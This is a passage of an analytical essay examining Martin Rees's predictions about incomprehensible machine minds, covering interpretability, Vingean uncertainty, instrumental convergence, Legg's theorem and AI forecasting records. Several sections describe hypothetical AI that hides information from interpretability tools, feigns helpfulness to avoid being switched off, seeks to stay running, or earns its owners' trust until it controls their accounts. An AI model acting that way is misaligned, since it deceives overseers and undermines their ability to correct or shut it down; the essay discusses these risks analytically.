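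None of these results shows that a network relies on a concept humans cannot grasp, but the tools are poorly suited to finding one. Gurnee and colleagues' technique links each pattern to a word, so it can't properly describe an idea for which no language has a word. Shone and Dunlap also interpret neurons largely by the words associated with them. Even if many results were readable, the remaining activity could still contain some unreadable concepts. The chess study of AlphaZero has a similar limitation, since it kept only ideas that another network could learn.

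Sharkey and colleagues point out that networks can predict the structures of proteins, which people cannot do unaided, and infer that these networks represent something about the world that we don't yet know. That is a good reason to look for new concepts inside them. But not knowing something is much weaker evidence that people can't understand it than failing to learn it from a good explanation. The current evidence best supports the view that networks are hard to understand mainly because of their size, which the way they store information makes worse, and partly because the field is young.

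### Advantages over studying a brain

Researchers have far better access to a neural network than to a brain. They can copy the network, pause it, record every number inside it, change one component and run the same input again. A neuroscientist can observe only part of a living brain and can never return it to exactly an earlier state. Sharkey and colleagues note that nobody has a mechanistic understanding of how humans write text either. If people eventually understand an artificial mind better than their own, better access to it will probably be a large part of the reason.

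In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner found two internal features, or patterns of activity, that both seemed to represent the colour green. Suppressing one changed the model's answer to a question about the colour of grass from green to red. Suppressing the other did not affect that answer but changed the model's answer about green's numerical code on web pages to the code for blue. The experiment thus revealed a difference between the features that was not apparent from their labels.

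Even complete access to a network doesn't guarantee a unique explanation of how it works. Barez and colleagues describe three successive studies that each explained small networks trained on a type of algebra. The second study found that the first explanation was incomplete, and the third found that both earlier explanations were. Outsiders also can't look inside most of the strongest models, because the companies that own them keep the weights private.

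AI could take over much of the labour. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 84 small circuits, most of which researchers had built for testing, so their workings were known. The agents observed each component, proposed what it did and tested the idea by intervening. They produced useful explanations, but none of the four models tested was best throughout. Goel and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank similar-looking features by how likely each was to change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5, it scored 0.446 with the standard descriptions and 0.355 when also told what the features were connected to, and the researchers call the problem "far from solved".

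AI already lets people do interpretability research that they could not have done themselves. In *J-space, open models*, Elie describes how Anthropic's model Fable ran follow-up experiments on Gurnee and colleagues' work almost autonomously. Elie is not an expert in the field and says he would never have had the time to run them, but he did spend some time understanding the results. If many people worked this way, the number of published explanations could grow much faster than the number that anyone understood.

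People can at least test the predictions these explanations make. If an AI reports that a component makes a model say "green", a researcher can suppress the component and see whether the answer changes, without having to trust the AI. It is harder to confirm that an explanation leaves out nothing important. For example, the circuits matched GPT-2's correct answers but not its errors.

The advantage over brains could also shrink. Barez and colleagues warn that sufficiently capable models may learn to hide information from published tools, for instance by spreading it across many components. Researchers could look for this by keeping older models and running the same tests on old and new ones. If a new model behaved the same way as an old one but the tool could no longer find the activity behind that behavior, they would have reason to suspect the information had moved.

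## What can be predicted about minds nobody can follow

Rees expects minds that humans cannot comprehend, yet he also predicts that they may prefer zero gravity and need not be aggressive. It is hard to see how anyone could know what such a mind would do, or even that it was beyond understanding. Chess players face a small version of this puzzle when they play a strong program. They cannot tell which move it will make, but they can be almost certain that it will win. They can also discover that its reasons are beyond them if it keeps winning and they repeatedly fail to explain how.

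The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named this condition Vingean uncertainty, after Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online encyclopedia, explains it using Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making them. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted all its moves. But they had written the program to look for winning positions, so they knew its moves would lead toward a win. As an agent becomes more capable, people grow less sure of its next action and more sure of the result.

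This confidence about the result does not come from forecasts of single moves. Suppose a weak player assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, such as 30% for moving a knight and 2% for giving up a bishop. A second opponent, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The player's forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance against RandomBlue. She should worry if Deep Blue gives up the bishop, because its search has probably found something she missed, but be pleased if RandomBlue does, because it picked at random a move she had reason to think was bad.

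In *Belief in Intelligence*, from Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky explains that he believes Kasparov is a better player than an ordinary grandmaster because he expects different results from them, even though he would guess the same moves for both. A reader commented that if we know the odds of each bounce in a pinball machine, we can work out that the ball will reach the bottom. Knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's moves, however, would not be enough to predict who wins, because we also need to know that he is trying to win.

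This kind of prediction therefore requires a known goal and a record of past results. The record can make the prediction quite precise. Under the standard chess rating formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points, and one rated 800 points above should score about 99%. The formula uses only past results, not knowledge of chess. It cannot predict how a program that has never played would score, or how well a chess program would run a factory.

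Knowing how skilled an agent is helps much less in predicting what it will do if its goal is unknown. In losing chess, the winner is the first player to get rid of all their pieces. A spectator who knew that a program played brilliantly, but not whether it was playing chess or losing chess, could not say whether it would finish with most of its pieces or none. Arbital suggests inferring an agent's goal from what its past actions have achieved, which works while circumstances stay much the same. But if an AI has made money for its owners for ten years, it might want them to be rich, or it might want their trust until it controls all their accounts. Both goals fit its past behaviour equally well, but they lead to very different behaviour in the eleventh year.

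### Limits and useful sub-goals

Some predictions about a mind require no knowledge of its goals or track record. A careful child can learn to draw every game of noughts and crosses, and no mind, however intelligent, can then beat her. Arbital notes that superhuman play is impossible in games this simple because people already know the best moves.

Mathematics also limits what a mind can find out. Suppose someone encrypts a digit by adding a secret random digit and keeping only the last digit of the total, so that 4 plus 9 becomes 3. The original could have been any digit from 0 to 9, since each of them becomes 3 when the right secret digit is added. If the sender uses a new secret random digit for every digit in a message, no mind, however intelligent, can recover the message from the encrypted text alone.

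Physics sets further limits. A signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, depending on their positions. A mind split between the two planets would need at least that long to finish any thought that required both halves. But these limits hold only if the physics behind them is right. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun had almost certainly not shone for 500 million years. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old. Kelvin's reasoning was sound for the energy sources he knew, but he did not know about nuclear fusion. A superior mind might find a similar gap in present physics.

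Limits show only what a mind cannot do. Sub-goals that are useful for many ends offer more guidance about what it will do. Arbital describes people finding a huge alien machine whose purpose they cannot guess. They could still infer from its superconducting cables that the builders wanted to move electricity efficiently, a sub-goal that would serve many purposes.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this reasoning to AI in 2008, and others now call the idea instrumental convergence. A simple example is a machine that must choose between two doors, one leading to nine rooms and the other to a single room, with no way back. If its goal is to reach a particular room, and each of the ten is equally likely to be that room, it will choose the first door nine times out of ten. Money, computing power and staying switched on are like the first door. They keep more outcomes within reach,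 so machines with very different aims might all seek them.

The main objection is that developers don't pick goals at random. If they train a machine to want the tenth room, it will choose the second door every time, and the calculation doesn't apply. Many real tasks are also too small for the sub-goals to matter. A machine that only wants to translate a letter and then stop would gain nothing by taking over a data centre. Defenders reply that developers can't be sure which goals their training has produced, and that one capable machine with a large, lasting aim might be enough to cause serious harm.

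Both points are fair, and they narrow the prediction. It is strong for an agent that pursues a large aim over many years and weak for one that does small jobs. To apply the argument, people still have to know roughly what kind of goals the machine has, even though the argument seemed to make that unnecessary.

### Answers that people can check

People can also wait for a mind to produce an answer and then check it, which is often far easier than finding it. For example, someone looking for a factor of 2,021,027 by trying each prime in turn would find one on the 169th attempt, at 1,009. If a machine reports that the number is 1,009 × 2,003, she can confirm this with one multiplication. The difference in effort grows quickly for larger numbers. An ordinary computer multiplies two 300-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but no published method lets it recover them from the product in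 a human lifetime.

Nobody has proved that a gap like this is unavoidable. The P versus NP problem, which remained open in late November 2026, asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. If the answer were yes, and someone found a practical method, people could find for themselves almost any answer they could check.

Formal proofs are the best case for checking. Yates notes that mathematicians usually take months to check a major proof, whereas the Riemann proof passed in a day. In the lecture slides *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) gives three reasons mathematics is unusually suitable for AI: anyone can verify a proof objectively, the work needs no physical experiments, and a huge amount of good data is available. He contrasts mathematics with AI's performance on tasks that are subjective or depend on the real world.

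Many claims cannot be checked quickly. If a machine reports that a huge number has a factor, it can show the factor, but it has nothing comparable to show when it reports that a disease has no cheap cure. A plan to reform a country's schools may take decades to evaluate, and by then people will be living with the results.

A mind's values are even harder to predict. Suppose one machine wants to help people and another wants only to avoid being switched off. While people can switch it off, the second has good reason to behave exactly like the first, so no number of helpful answers would show which machine gave them. Researchers could look for a difference inside the machines, but they could not be sure of finding it. People could therefore check thousands of a mind's answers, come to rely on it, and still not know what it would do with more power.

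### What Legg's theorem does and does not imply

Predicting what a mind will do is a different task, but it also has a mathematical limit, which Shane Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006). He considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program could generate. A predictor sees the sequence so far and guesses the next symbol. It learns the sequence if, after some point, it makes no more mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The complexity of a predictor, *K*(*p*), is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

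Legg's proof uses a trick that defeats any predictor, which is to run the predictor and always write down the opposite of its guess. Take a predictor that guesses 0 at first and afterwards repeats the last symbol it saw. The opposite sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The predictor is wrong every time, although a child could continue the pattern. To generate the sequence, a program needs only the predictor itself and a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. It follows that

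if *p* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, then *K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*,

where *c* is a constant that does not depend on *n*. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence, and a predictor that can learn all sequences up to a high level of complexity must be very complex itself.

The theorem does not rule out humans predicting a mind more complex than their own, because it concerns learning every sequence up to some level of complexity, not any particular one. If a sequence starts with a million random digits and continues with only 0s, someone who always guesses 0 will be right about every digit after the first million. Similarly, a chess program may be far more complex than anything its opponent could hold in her head, but if it always beats her, she can easily predict the result of their next game.

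Legg also proves that the sequences that demand complex predictors are practically impossible to compute. One short, fixed program can learn any sequence whose first *n* symbols take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce, for all large enough *n*. When *n* is 100, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, and a computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years. No mind that acted in the real world could take so long over a hundred decisions. Human forecasters couldn't use Legg's program, however, because it runs every program up to *n* bits long, each for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. He adds that a version of his main theorem holds even when the measure of complexity includes computing time, so there are still sequences that forecasters who have to work quickly cannot predict.

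The trick in the proof could matter in practice, because a machine with an accurate model of how people predict it could do the opposite of whatever they expected. But doing so would often work against the machine's own goals. If people had correctly guessed a chess program's best move, it could surprise them only by playing a different one, which would usually be worse, so a program trying to win would play the move they expected.

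Legg also proved that any given formal system of mathematics has a complexity limit. For any level above that limit, nobody can use the system to prove that a predictor can learn all sequences up to that level, even when it can. Legg estimates the limit at around 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of ordinary text. He concludes that people will have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment. Machines that design their successors would have to do the same. Arbital points out that a designer in this position has to judge a successor without knowing exactly what it will do. A superhuman machine might therefore be as uncertain about its successors as its own makers were about it.

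### How the forecasts have fared

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) propose classifying predictions about AI by type before judging them. Their five test cases include the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts and Omohundro's argument about useful sub-goals. Rees makes at least two types of prediction, describing what future minds will be like and estimating when they will overtake humans. So far, events provide evidence mainly about his dates.

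In 2015, Rees estimated that machines would overtake humans in one or two centuries, between about 2115 and 2215. Only eleven years have passed, so the forecast could be wrong by now only if machines have already overtaken humans. Rees also wrote that year that few people doubted machines would surpass "more and more of our distinctively human capabilities", and that cautious people expected this to take centuries rather than decades. Machines have since gone further in mathematics than the cautious expected. But Tao calls AI's abilities "extremely jagged", and Rees never specified what would count as overtaking humans. Someone could therefore argue that it happened in 2026, judging by mathematics, or that it has barely begun, judging by the ability to run an economy.

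Tao's own forecast was easier to test. Zador reports that on a podcast in October 2026, Tao said AI still could not tackle the Riemann hypothesis and that it would take something beyond current AI. He suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Alpöge announced the proof five weeks later. In March, Tao had said that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a link between areas that nobody had connected before. He may have been partly right. The proof seems to need no new type of mathematics, but its long chain of theta lifts could count as such a link.

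Others were wrong about the date too. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035 only days before the announcement. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the estimate had been in the 2040s as recently as July, but warns that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date. When someone asked Claude about a 40-day window, it put the chance of a proof at 0.05%. If a proof had been equally likely on any day and had even odds of arriving by 2035, that chance would have been about 0.8%, or sixteen times as high.

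These misses are weak evidence about forecasts in general. Tao, Metaculus and Claude were all wrong about the same event, so their misses are closer to one failure than three. People also remember the forecasts that fail. If good forecasters gave each of 200 events a 1% chance of happening by a certain date, about two would happen by then, and those two would get the attention. Tao notes that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved despite massive spending on computing. Anyone who predicted in January that AI would not solve those problems in 2026 has been right so far, but such successes are rarely reported.

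Predictions have also been wrong in both directions. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, which was too early. In 1968, the chess master David Levy bet $1,000 that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978. *Chess and Informatics* records that he won the bet by beating the program Chess 4.7 by 4½ points to 1½, and that Deep Blue beat Kasparov 19 years later. A sceptic who was right about the next ten years could therefore still be wrong about the next thirty.

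Some people concluded that the Riemann hypothesis must have been easier than everyone thought. Häggström quotes Nate Soares's reply, which granted this but added that finding much more efficient AI algorithms might also be easier than expected. That is a good reason to take early dates more seriously, but not to replace one confident date with another, as some people seem to have done. In about a week, a betting market's odds that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.

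Most importantly for Rees's claim, all these forecasts were about when a machine would solve a problem, so their failure is no guide to whether people could understand the solution.

### Whether aliens would be machines

Rees also applies his forecast to other worlds. Many stars are older than the Sun, so life around them could have started earlier and passed beyond its organic stage long ago. In his essay on first contact, Rees conjectures that any beings a search might reveal will not be organic and will have left their home planet, and that we "won't be able to fathom their intentions".

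He bases the first conjecture on how long each stage lasts. A flesh-and-blood civilisation might be detectable for a few thousand years, while its machines could survive for billions. Suppose the organic stage lasts 5,000 years and the machine stage a billion. Even if only one civilisation in a thousand reaches the machine stage, there would be, on average, a million machine years for every 5,000 organic years, and more than 99% of the civilisations detectable at any moment would be machines.

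That calculation assumes that both kinds are equally easy to detect. But Rees himself thinks the machines may live far from any planet and have no urge to expand, which could make them harder to detect. If they were a thousand times harder to find, the million machine years would count as only a thousand, and five out of six detections would be of organic beings. The argument also assumes that civilisations elsewhere turn into machines, which nobody has yet observed.

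Astronomers could test parts of the idea if they detected a radio signal. The frequency of a signal from a planet's surface would rise and fall slightly as the planet turned and circled its star, so they could tell it from a signal sent from deep space. But a transmitter in deep space would not necessarily mean that machines had replaced their makers. The Voyager probes, for example, send signals from beyond the planets, and they were built by people living on Earth.

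The summary of Rees's article in Scientific American suggests that a takeover by machines may explain "where the aliens are hiding". Finding no signals does little to test this idea, because quiet machines and an empty galaxy would both produce silence. If quiet machines had a 99% chance of escaping notice and an empty galaxy were certain to produce no signal, silence would very slightly favour the empty galaxy.

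The conjecture about intentions is the hardest to test. If astronomers could not understand a message, they might just have too little information. Humans wrote Egyptian hieroglyphs, yet nobody could read them for about 1,400 years, until the Rosetta Stone made it possible to decipher them. The conjecture is also in tension with Rees's other remarks. He can reasonably predict that machines might build large structures in zero gravity, because that follows from physics and from goals that many minds might share. He has much less basis for predicting that they will be peaceful, because that depends on what they value.

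### Observations that would change the odds

Searches for aliens may never settle any of this, but developments on Earth could. Each part of the claim should become more or less credible as people observe the following:

- **Future minds will be designed.** This would become more likely if engineers could predict a new model's abilities and faults before training it, and usually turned out to be right. It would become less likely if unwanted traits kept spreading despite developers' efforts, or if AI systems went feral.
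- **They will change at a technological pace.** The best support would be AI systems that repeatedly designed, trained and tested better successors within weeks. Several years in which each improvement took more time and computing power than the last would count against it.
- **Humans will not comprehend them.** Confidence should rise if even a short machine proof defeated human experts after decades of good teaching. It should fall if people learned to explain the whole Riemann proof and then did the same with later discoveries.
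- **People can still predict what such minds will achieve.** Forecasters could record in advance what an AI with a stated goal would accomplish. If they did well on results while failing to guess its methods, Vingean uncertainty would describe the situation accurately. If systems with long, reliable records began to pursue something else as soon as they gained new powers, even predictions about results would be unsafe.
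- **Machines will overtake humans within a century or two.** Factories and power stations that AI systems built, ran and repaired without human help would make this more likely. A worldwide limit on AI that held for several decades would make it less likely.
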